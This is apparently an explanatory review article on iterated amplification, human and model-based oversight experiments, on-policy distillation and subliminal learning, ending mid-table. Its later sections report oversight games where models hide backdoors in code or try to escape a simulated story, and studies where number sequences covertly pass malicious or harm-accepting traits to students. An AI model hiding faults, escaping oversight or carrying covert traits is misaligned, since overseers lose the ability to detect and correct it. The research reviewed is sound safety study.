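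One player remembered opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began to find that splitting a problem is work that someone needs time to do. They started to mark which notes were worth reading, and some gave up their turns to tidy the document and list the next steps.

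Relay differs from amplification, in which H puts separate questions to its helpers and keeps track of the whole. A relay player inherits the whole task and has to reconstruct the overall picture from notes. Goldhaber and Evans accept that their results matter less if tree-shaped splitting is what matters. They also could not tell whether the problems, the players or the software caused the low score.

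### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought then switched from splitting up the task of producing work to splitting up the task of evaluating it. If human or AI experts produce an answer and an argument for it, people who each see only a small part might still be able to judge the answer. This fits the view that checking work is easier than producing it.

In the experiment reported by Ought (2020), the team wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each argument was a tree with the main claim at the top and supporting claims below it. Deeper trees had further support below those claims. A participant judged one step without seeing the review or the other steps. The experiment involved only people and no machine learning, but *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* presents it as a test of whether amplification and debate are viable.

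People who judged the main claim alone did no better than chance at telling whether it was true, which is unsurprising because they had not read the review. People who judged one or two levels of the argument below it did better than chance across a range of settings. Arguments for false claims tended to contain an implausible step, and some participants noticed it without knowing what the whole argument was for.

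That is evidence for the principle, but beating chance is a weak test, and Ought cautioned that the study had methodological limitations. Checking an argument step by step also inherently produces false alarms. Suppose a sound argument has ten steps and a checker has a 5% chance of wrongly doubting each one. If one doubtful step is enough to reject the argument, about 40% of such arguments fail. Allowing more doubtful steps would mean accepting more false arguments. An obfuscated argument would pass under either rule because nobody can locate its error.

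At the height of this research, Ought had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week. It also tried having language models split the tasks, and reached 30% accuracy on a set of complex questions about web pages. That result reflects the models of the time, but judging a step without its context is difficult whether people or models do the splitting.

### People with a model to help them

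In amplification, a person gets help from models and has to decide when to believe them. Bowman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using an approach called sandwiching. The model is more capable than the participants in some ways but less capable than experts, so the experimenters can check the results. Participants discussed difficult questions with an unreliable chat assistant. Their final answers were more accurate than both the model's answers and their own unaided ones.

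This looked like amplification working in its simplest form, with one person and one helper. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation. On the questions that tested factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Participants could have beaten the model by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy needs no skill at judging the model's arguments, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person does.

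Recchia and colleagues then ran a study in which the strategy would not work. They gave 192 people questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct.

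People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the model, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer. They trusted its wrong answers less than its right ones, but not by enough to make up for the good advice they rejected. Offering a £6 bonus made no difference.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They reached 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for the other group, and did better on questions where the model was wrong. But the difference in overall accuracy was not significant, because they were also more reluctant to move towards the model's answer in general. In 40 of the 72 conversations where somebody overcame a wrong answer from the model, the person had noticed a contradiction in the model's answers or combined its answers under different kinds of questioning. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the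 conversation.

In a second study, people read longer answers from GPT-4 and could check the claims online. Checking made them more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Giving human overseers more time and tools therefore does not automatically make them better at overseeing amplification.

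### Evidence without a verdict

People do better when a helper gives them material for a judgement rather than the judgement itself. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied fact-checking on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted people.

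The checker was much weaker on the 280 sentences it was least sure about, where it scored 60.5% and the people scored 71.3%. Handing only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues then showed different groups different parts of the checker's work. Only the version with search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, improved their accuracy significantly. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3%.

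Seeing the reasoning and the verdict together gave people no overall benefit, because it helped them when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong. The quotations helped when the verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

As the raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, this time counting individual ratings. The quotations then stopped making a difference, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made the raters less accurate than they were without help. Results from a single session with beginners may therefore be a poor guide to how a team that judges answers every day would perform.

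Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, come closest to testing the kind of task splitting used in amplification. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one condition, a Gemini model divided each task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Groups of three people voted on each item.

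Accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with it, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that Gemini got wrong when working alone. Per 1,000 items, that works out to about 73 more right answers where Gemini was also right, and about 53 fewer where it was wrong and a human overseer would need to correct it.

This matters more in a loop than in a single task, because a developer might train the next model on these judgements, which look like an improvement. That model would inherit more of the helper's mistakes than one trained on unaided judgements. The share of unsafe agent plans that people caught fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

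The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the change. It also wasn't a fair test of splitting in general, because people were mostly reviewing finished work. On one large set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in most sessions it left none blank. An overseer who answers the subquestions before seeing the model's answers might stay more independent, and Shi and colleagues suggest testing this.

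Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, in which human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Teams fell below that benchmark when making decisions but exceeded it when creating content. They also tended to do well when the person was stronger than the AI and badly when the AI was stronger, which is the situation amplification is meant for. According to Jain and colleagues, the same review found that teams do better when the AI does some of the subtasks instead of the entire task.

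How well a task splits depends less on the number of pieces than on how much of the whole a helper has to know to handle one of them. Fact-checking splits well because each claim has its own evidence, and a quotation means much the same without the rest of the page. Debugging is harder to divide, since the fault may lie in how two parts fit together.

### Summarising whole books

OpenAI tested task splitting by using it to summarize whole books (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). This was the most ambitious test of splitting on a realistic task up to that time.

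A program cut the book into passages short enough for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to read. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. With each later piece, the model also received earlier summaries as context for the story so far.

People trained the model on these small tasks by writing example summaries for it to imitate and by comparing pairs of its summaries to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. They didn't have to read a whole book to do this. They needed only the passage to judge a summary of it, and only the model's summaries from the level below to judge a higher-level one.

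The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, too recently for GPT-3 to have been trained on them. Two people read each book, and each wrote a summary and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Human summaries scored about 6 on average. About 5% of the best model's summaries reached that level, and about 15% scored at least 5.

A few summaries were therefore as good as a person's, and most were clearly worse. Many read like a list of events with little to connect them. The splitting explains part of this. Whoever summarises chapter two cannot know that a broken clock will solve the murder in chapter thirty, and once a summary drops the clock, no later step can restore it. If each of three levels kept such a detail 80% of the time, about half of all such details would reach the final summary:

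0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

A judge who sees only one step will not notice the loss, since the summary of chapter two, for example, may be excellent by every standard that judge can apply.

GPT-3 was also a weak writer by later standards, and a newer model that can fit an entire novel in its context window would have less need to split it. The low scores therefore reflect both the trained model's limited ability and the information lost in splitting the book. We can't tell from the ratings how much each contributed, but better models alone would reduce only the first problem.

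The project also tested only part of amplification. The program always split a book by length, and people never chose which questions to ask. In amplification, an overseer could have asked a helper to go back to chapter two and look for the clock.

### Do most problems factor?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022) that hard problems mostly do not split in the way the scheme needs. Ought's relay gives this view some support. The players could all program and the problems were small, but the pieces depended on one another, and no player saw enough of the problem to understand how. Research is even harder to split, because people usually learn how to divide a problem by making progress on it, and they may have done most of the thinking by the time they can write a good list of subquestions.

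Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a task does not have to be efficient, as long as it helps at all. They add that human organisations often do much better than individuals, despite internal politics that copies of a model would not have.

This reply makes the requirement smaller, but each round must still meet it. If each round adds 10% to a system's ability and distillation loses nothing, 20 rounds multiply the ability by almost seven. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the system never gets more than about 21% above where it started. Any gain is enough to start the loop, but how far it goes depends on whether the later, harder questions can still be split. None of these experiments ran long enough on an open-ended task to find out.

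Defenders also point out that the human trials were small. A chain of 41 people is far smaller than the trees that amplification imitates, which could use thousands of people just to work out how to divide the problem. Ought expected to need help from automation to reach such sizes, and did not expect a few dozen people with ten minutes each to solve the hardest exercises in a textbook. It chose experiments that would support a case for safety if they succeeded but would not refute the idea if they failed.

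That is a fair defence of Ought, but it leaves the idea hard to test. If small trees may fail because they are small, and nobody can afford large trees made of people, then only experiments with trained models can test the idea.

Another reply is that everyone already thinks in pieces. A mathematician who works on a proof for a year starts each morning from yesterday's notes, and one relay player said the game felt like working with oneself across time. But the mathematician also has a year of accumulated understanding, most of it not in the notes, which the relay player lacked. Distillation might supply something similar. In the 2018 puzzles, X read all the facts while H saw only a few at a time, and X could find shortcuts that H's method did not contain. A student trained on a million answers produced by splitting tasks might likewise develop a feel for the whole problem that no single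 helper had. But it would learn from the helpers' answers, so splitting must first produce enough correct ones.

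## Experiments on training language models from stronger teachers

Unlike the human trials, experiments with language models can test whether a student improves at a task by training on an amplified system's answers or scores, and whether it improves again when developers repeat the step.

The full loop has had little testing of this kind. Jain and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team behind the fact-checking study, list iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among methods that researchers have proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. A full test would run the whole loop for several rounds on open-ended questions, with an independent way to grade the answers. Each of the main language-model experiments leaves out at least part of this.

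### Critiques, votes and longer reasoning

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, gave much of the overseer's work to a model with a short list of written principles. A model trained only to be helpful first answered a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The same model criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle, then rewrote the answer to address the criticism. After several rounds, Anthropic trained a student model to give the final version directly.

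In the second stage, the student wrote pairs of answers and a model picked the one that better fitted a principle. Those choices were used to train a reward model, which supplied the scores for reinforcement learning. People still provided the feedback on helpfulness, but the model that compared the answers provided the labels for harm. Crowdworkers judged the result less harmful than a model trained on human labels for harm.

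The overseer here is hardly stronger than the student. It is the same kind of model, given a principle and a chance to review the answer. That was enough because a model can often detect a fault in a finished answer that it would not have avoided while writing. However, repeated revision will not fix faults that the model cannot detect.

A judge can also become stronger by judging the same thing many times. In 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a generalist reward model that writes its own principles for each question, criticises the answers by those principles, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. The principles vary from run to run, so separate runs assess different qualities. Adding up the scores lets sound runs outweigh poor ones. It also allows finer distinctions, since the total of 32 runs can range from 32 to 320. The judgements became more accurate with more runs,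 and more accurate still when a second model discarded the weakest runs before the scores were added.

The main results are for the judge, not for a student trained on its votes. But they show that extra computation can produce a better evaluation signal without a better model, as long as the runs do not all make the same mistake.

Yu and colleagues (2024) at Meta did something similar with answers. They had a Llama 2 model write intermediate text before answering questions, kept only the answers that came out the same across several tries, and trained the model to give those answers directly. On one task, joining the last letters of several words, the original model got 30% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it wrote intermediate text first. After training, it got 98% right answering directly.

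A student can outperform its teacher in this way because the filter removes most of the teacher's wrong answers before training. But the method failed on school mathematics problems, where the student could not learn to answer without writing out the steps. Some reasoning may need more steps than a direct answer allows, in which case distillation cannot compress it.

### Two pipelines that borrow the name

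Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) announces four models with 70 to 671 billion parameters, which the company says it built using iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification here means letting the model reason at length before it answers. Distillation means training it to reach the same conclusion with little or no reasoning, so that the next round of reasoning starts from a better first guess. The company compares this to AlphaGo, whose network learned from its own search.

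Deep Cogito trained the three smaller models to give better direct answers. It also gave the largest a training signal for the reasoning itself, to discourage digressions. Deep Cogito reports that this model matches the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 with 60% shorter reasoning chains, and that all eight of its models so far cost less than $3.5 million in total.

These are a company's claims about its own products, and the announcement doesn't give results for each round, so readers cannot tell whether the third round added anything to the second or how much of the gain came from the data. The pipeline also doesn't use a person to split up questions. The earlier *Cogito v1 Preview* called the method promising and said the work was at an early stage, with a fraction of the computation that developers normally use at this point in training.

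*SAGE-32B* (2026) uses "Distillation and Amplification" in yet another sense. A DeepSeek model attempted tasks on websites and computers, and its 5 million recorded attempts became training data for a smaller student. Each correct command came with three wrong versions, such as booking a flight for a past date, and the student had to recognise them as errors. It also learned to write a corrected answer after seeing a failed one and a critique of it. This may well be a good way to train an agent, but there is no loop, because the teacher is a finished model from another company and the student never helps to build a better teacher.

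### On-policy distillation, token by token

Distillation has received far more attention than amplification, because companies want small models that perform like large ones. Several now use on-policy distillation when they train models for release.

A student model that copies its teacher's finished work sees only the situations the teacher gets into. When it works alone, it soon makes a mistake the teacher never makes, and its training contains no example of how to continue from there. Errors then lead to more errors, especially in long answers. In reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own attempts, but it may get only one grade for a whole solution, which doesn't show whether it misread the question or made an arithmetic error.

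Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company published in October 2025, explains the alternatives through chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Copying is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a beginner will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade every move the beginner makes. It works as follows:

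1. The student writes an attempt at the task.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), given everything before it.
3. The signal for each token is log p(teacher) − log p(student).
4. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely.

Suppose the student writes "add" with probability 0.6 at a point where the teacher gives that word a probability of 0.03. The signal is ln(0.03/0.6), or about −3, so the student becomes less likely to write "add" there. If the student gives another word a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the signal is about +0.7.

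The teacher scores the student's own work only by how closely it resembles what the teacher would write. The score is therefore an imitation signal, although it resembles an evaluation signal because it is applied to the student's work.

Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts. The student, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave the heaviest penalties to the words that began each wrong line of thought. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the preceding reasoning.

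Because each token gets its own score, the signal can show where an attempt went wrong, which a single grade cannot do. The signal does not measure whether the attempt is correct. The method trains each token only on its own score and ignores the token's effect on later tokens. Thinking Machines Lab tried taking later tokens into account and found no improvement.

### The two directions of KL divergence

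The sum of these signals, averaged over the student's attempts, measures how far the student is from the teacher. With the sign reversed, it is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The forward version takes its average over the teacher's answers instead. If T(a) and S(a) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to an answer a, the two are:

Forward: KL(T‖S) = Σ T(a) log [T(a)/S(a)]

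Reverse: KL(S‖T) = Σ S(a) log [S(a)/T(a)]

Training on text the teacher has written reduces the forward divergence, while on-policy distillation reduces the reverse one. Both are zero when student and teacher agree exactly, but they penalise different mistakes. With only two possible answers, A and B:

| | Teacher | Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student neglects an answer the teacher often gives | A 50%, B 50% | A 99%, B 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
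| The student often gives an answer the teacher avoids | A 99%, B 1% | A 50%, B 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

The forward figure in the first row, for example, is:

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.61

A student trained with forward KL therefore tries to cover everything the teacher does, including methods it cannot carry out. With reverse KL, it can learn just one of the teacher's methods. This suits a weaker student, but it would not help the builder of the block tower, because a teacher who never builds slowly gives the slow method a very low probability.

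Reverse KL also has a limitation, because the student gets feedback only on what it writes and so cannot learn something it would never write. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of an assistant that needs to know a company's internal documents. A model that has never seen them will not produce their contents by chance, so the teacher has nothing to reinforce. Developers usually train the student on relevant text before using on-policy distillation.

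The lab also calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a student close to its teacher must produce outputs to which the teacher assigns high probability. This is true of the divergence itself, if the teacher behaves as the developer wants. But real training uses noisy scores for single tokens, and students have learned to raise those scores while their answers collapsed.

### How much it saves

In its mathematics experiment, Thinking Machines Lab started with the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and trained it on 400,000 problems with worked answers from another model. The model then scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 problems.

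Extrapolating from the trend over the first 400,000 problems, the lab estimates that reaching 70% by copying alone would have taken about 2 million problems, with 9 to 30 times as much computation for the extra ten points. The lower figure assumes the worked answers already exist. Nobody ran the longer training to check the estimate, and such trends can level off.

The multiple also leaves out the computation for the first stage, which both routes share. Including it reduces the saving to a factor of three to five, which is still large and is a better estimate of what a developer starting from nothing would save.

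The Qwen team reported that reinforcement learning raised a model's score on the same benchmark from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. Thinking Machines Lab quotes these figures but did not rerun the reinforcement learning. Neither total includes training the teacher, which required a more compute-intensive method.

### When a better teacher teaches less

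Thinking Machines Lab had planned to use Qwen3-32B as the teacher in that experiment. It switched to Qwen3-8B, a model the same size as the student, because the smaller teacher worked slightly better.

In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model from four teachers of different strength. The strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning on mathematics, was the least effective. A 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with the same kind of extra training produced the best student.

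To find out why, they compared the teacher's average signal on the student's correct attempts with its average signal on the wrong ones:

I = average signal when right − average signal when wrong

Suppose the average is −0.2 per token on correct attempts and −0.5 on wrong ones. Then the value of I is +0.3, and the teacher's signal pushes the student towards correct answers. If the two averages are swapped, I is −0.3 and training pushes the student towards its own mistakes. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, the value of I stayed below zero, presumably because the teacher gave lower probability to the student's clumsy but sound reasoning than to some of its fluent errors.

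The result changed when the student had already been through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The averages below, calculated from the scores that Wang and colleagues report on four sets of competition problems, come from runs that capped the signal any one token could give:

| | Score before distillation | After learning from the 1.7B teacher | After learning from the 4B teacher |
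|---|---|---|---|
| Base student | 0.7% | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| Post-trained student | 8.7% | 33.4% | 34.4% |
| Teacher's own score | – | 33.4% | 54.0% |

Wang and colleagues say that the 4-billion-parameter teacher decisively outperforms the smaller one when the student is post-trained, but it leads by one point on these averages and trails on one of the four sets. The base student's failure is also less severe in the final scores than in their description of the training. They describe that student as staying near 2% on AIME 2025 throughout, but their results table lists scores between 9.4% and 13.5% for the same teacher and student.

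More notably, little of the teacher's extra skill reached either student. The stronger teacher scored more than 20 points above the weaker one, but using it raised the students' scores by at most one point. In terms of the amplification loop, the loss in distillation grew almost as fast as the gain from amplification.

Developers can narrow the gap by first training the student on the teacher's answers, though this takes extra computation. They can also use a greater variety of problems. With the same amount of computation, Wang and colleagues got better results from many problems with one attempt each than from fewer problems with two or eight attempts each.

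*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for successful distillation. The student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must have abilities that the student has not already encountered in training. A teacher with higher scores may fail the second condition if it comes from the same model family as the student and was trained on the same data.

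Iterated amplification seems likely to meet the first condition, since copies of the student's predecessor do much of the teaching. It is less certain to meet the second, because the new student has little to learn if splitting a question just rearranges what the copies already know how to do.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that on-policy distillation mostly brings out abilities the student already has. They let models try each problem up to 1,024 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Distilled models did much better with up to 64 attempts, but the base model had caught up by 1,024. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts will almost certainly solve it within 1,024, so a student that solves it 20% of the time has almost no advantage with that many attempts.

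Turning a rare success into a reliable one is still useful, and AlphaGo Zero's network did roughly this with the results of its search. But any ability entirely new to the student then has to come from the amplification step or from other training. These experiments used only mathematics and students with 1.7 billion parameters, so the results might differ for larger models or other subjects.

### Repeating the step

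*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which successive generations of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were trained on the best of their predecessors' output. Each generation attempted a set of planning tasks. The researchers discarded the failed attempts, added the successful ones to the earlier data, and trained the next generation on the mixture. By the fifth generation, performance had more than doubled in every area they tested, and the later models could find much longer plans than the first.

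Repetition can therefore improve skill over several rounds, with no stronger model involved. The filter made this possible because anyone can check whether a plan reaches its goal. In that respect, the experiment is more like Go than like choosing between two transit systems. The researchers intend the filter to stand for users, who are more likely to share a model's output when it is right. But users who share convincing mistakes would pass those on to the next generation of models too.

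Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, consider what happens when models are the only judges. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. To estimate how often this would work, the researchers had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat a model with the opposite aim. These are the estimates when the final opponent is 400 points above the first overseer on a general rating of chatbot ability:

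| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, in a group of villagers, who the hidden killer is | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games. All four estimates fall further as the gap widens.

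Engels and colleagues derived these rates from single games between pairs of models rather than observing them over a chain of overseers. They gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, fitted curves showing how each rating rises with general ability, and used the curves to calculate how well the best chain would do.

The curves differ considerably between games. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained nothing, presumably because they faced each other. Backdoor Code favoured the attackers as ability rose, because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they hid their backdoors better.

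The calculation for a chain is simple. If the overseer has rating G and the opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding intermediate overseers narrows the gap in ability at each step but also adds steps that can fail. Whether they help depends mainly on who wins when the overseer and its opponent are equally able.

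Suppose the final system is 600 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each extra point of ability adds one point to the ratings on both sides. The formula then gives:

| Steps | Overseer 400 points ahead at equal ability | Neither side ahead at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 41% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 44% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 43% | 0.8% |

When the game favours the overseer, adding two intermediate overseers almost doubles the chance of success, and adding a third gives no further improvement. When the game favours neither side, each added overseer lowers the chance of success, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best. They also find that longer chains of overseers become worthwhile as the total gap in ability grows, in games where overseers gain more from ability than their opponents do.

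Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps fail independently, which is no more likely in a real chain than in repeated distillation. The models also deceived because they were instructed to, and nobody trained a student on the overseers' verdicts. An overseer could catch most bad behaviour in a game like this and still give a poor training signal.

The overseers in these games worked alone, except for the villagers in Mafia. Amplification would give each overseer helpers, which in this model could move a game from the right-hand column towards the left. Even 400 points of help would leave the example at 44%. For the whole chain to reach about 95%, the helpers would have to put an overseer roughly 900 points ahead of an equally able opponent.

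## Experiments on which traits a student inherits from its teacher

The inductive argument for iterated amplification assumes that an aligned overseer produces an aligned student. Nobody can yet measure alignment directly, so researchers have tested the assumption with simpler traits. They give a teacher a trait that is easy to detect, train a student on the teacher's outputs, and check whether the student acquires it.

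### Traits hidden in number sequences

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on these numbers became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, even though this training data never mentioned owls. They called the effect subliminal learning.

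The service they used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models is no longer available, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on smaller models that anyone can download. Their version works like this:

1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, tells the teacher to love a certain animal.
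2. The teacher continues 30,000 lists of numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction, and trains on those 10,000 replies.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

A second student trains on numbers from a copy that never had the instruction. This control separates the teacher's influence from any change in answers that training on numbers might cause by itself.

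The effect reappeared in Qwen2.5-7B and was larger for politicians than for animals. A student whose teacher was instructed to favour Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. The number sequences gave little sign of the teacher's preference. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the sequences of a teacher that favoured pandas from the control's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

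Students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The animal training also reduced the share of Qwen's replies that were valid answers to the question to about half, compared with about 99% for the control. Chess moves transmitted traits less strongly than numbers. Limiting the teacher to single digits made the effect stronger, although van der Weijden and colleagues had expected it to weaken because single digits leave less room for a hidden signal.

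The same method can transmit harmful behaviour. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student trained on number sequences from a teacher with a malicious system prompt gave malicious answers to ordinary questions 29.55% of the time.

### How numbers can carry a preference

A language model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can shift the model's behaviour in a particular way. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output.

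They measured one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

v(teacher) = average activations with the trait prompt − average activations with a neutral prompt

v(student) = average activations after training − average activations before training

The two vectors became more aligned during training, but they aligned little when the student trained on neutral numbers. When the researchers removed v(teacher) from the teacher's activations but kept the system prompt, the numbers transmitted almost none of the trait. Adding v(teacher) without the system prompt made the numbers transmit it again. Undoing the student's change along v(student) after training removed more than half of the trait, so the vector explains much of the effect but not all of it.

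This account also explains why some traits do not transfer to the student. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that a student rarely acquired a preference that a steering vector could not produce directly. Both steering and subliminal learning failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs.

Liu and colleagues describe how such a weak signal builds up. For each reply, they calculate a preference gap:

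G = log P(reply | trait prompt) − log P(reply | neutral prompt)

A single reply may have a positive or negative gap, but the average over the teacher's own replies cannot be negative, because it equals a KL divergence. Suppose a teacher writes only 3s and 7s. Normally it writes each half the time, but with the trait prompt it writes 7 with probability 0.55. A 7 has a gap of ln(0.55/0.5), or about 0.095, and a 3 has a gap of ln(0.45/0.5), or about −0.105. The average is:

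0.55 × 0.095 − 0.45 × 0.105 = 0.005

A single number is almost no evidence of which prompt the teacher had. But over 10,000 lists of ten numbers, the log-likelihood gap between the trait prompt and the neutral one adds up to about 500, which makes the trait prompt overwhelmingly more likely. This may be why a classifier that looks at short sequences detects almost nothing, while a student that trains on all of them changes its answers.

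The experiments are consistent with this explanation. At the start of training, the gap of a single reply correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how much that reply would move the student towards the trait. Liu and colleagues then sorted the replies into ten groups by their gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's total movement was between 0.77 and 0.85.

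Both accounts explain why a shared starting model matters. The slight preference for 7s comes from how one network connects its concepts, and another network may connect them differently. Blank and colleagues steered OLMo, which is from a different model family than Qwen, with OLMo's own vector for a trait. This made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers Qwen wrote under the same trait.

Iterated amplification comes close to meeting this condition by design. If the new student starts from the same base model as the copies that help to teach it, it can easily pick up their quirks, and checking the content of the training answers would not catch these quirks.

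### Why the effect comes and goes

Subliminal learning depends on the model and the training method. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a weaker effect in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost none in Mistral's Ministral. Most of the positive results come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead, none of three models acquired the trait. The effect also disappeared when they replaced the usual training algorithm, Adam, with plain gradient descent. Another group produced the effect with plain gradient descent after adjusting the settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

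A developer who retrains every weight might therefore avoid the problem, at least with number sequences. But the trait may still be in the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that would make a set of number sequences most probable. In theory, this should be the teacher's prompt. Their search found a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 for the best earlier method.

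They also recovered traits from datasets that had left the student unchanged. When they altered the training, either by adding meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt or by training only the table that turns tokens into numbers, some of the models that had seemed immune acquired the trait. If one student doesn't acquire a trait from a dataset, that is therefore weak evidence that the same data will be safe for another student.

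Checking the student only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss a change. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers 30 traits of each type, such as favourite colours or cities, and measured how much the student's training raised the probability of every possible answer. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 508 of those cases, an answer that gained more came from the same group as the teacher's favourite, such as the same colour family.

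When an emerald-loving teacher produces a green-loving student, the mismatch is harmless. It would matter more if the teacher deferred to its user and the student learned a similar trait, such as flattering the user. These experiments didn't test for mismatches in traits of that kind, but the result shows that a student can shift roughly towards its teacher's trait and still learn a different one.

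### Attitudes to harm in ordinary answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained students on a stronger model's correct answers to science questions, which is much closer to normal practice than distilling on random numbers.

They fine-tuned two teachers from Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one towards accepting a risk of harm to people and the other towards avoiding it. The teachers differed on ManagerBench, a test in which a model running an operation must choose between meeting its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. Both performed about as well as the original model on other tasks and refused harmful requests about as often.

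The teachers and the original model then answered 16,364 science and technology questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, so all three sets of training data covered the same questions with right answers. None of the data contained a harmful request or a refusal. The table shows how often each model avoided harm in ManagerBench:

| | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
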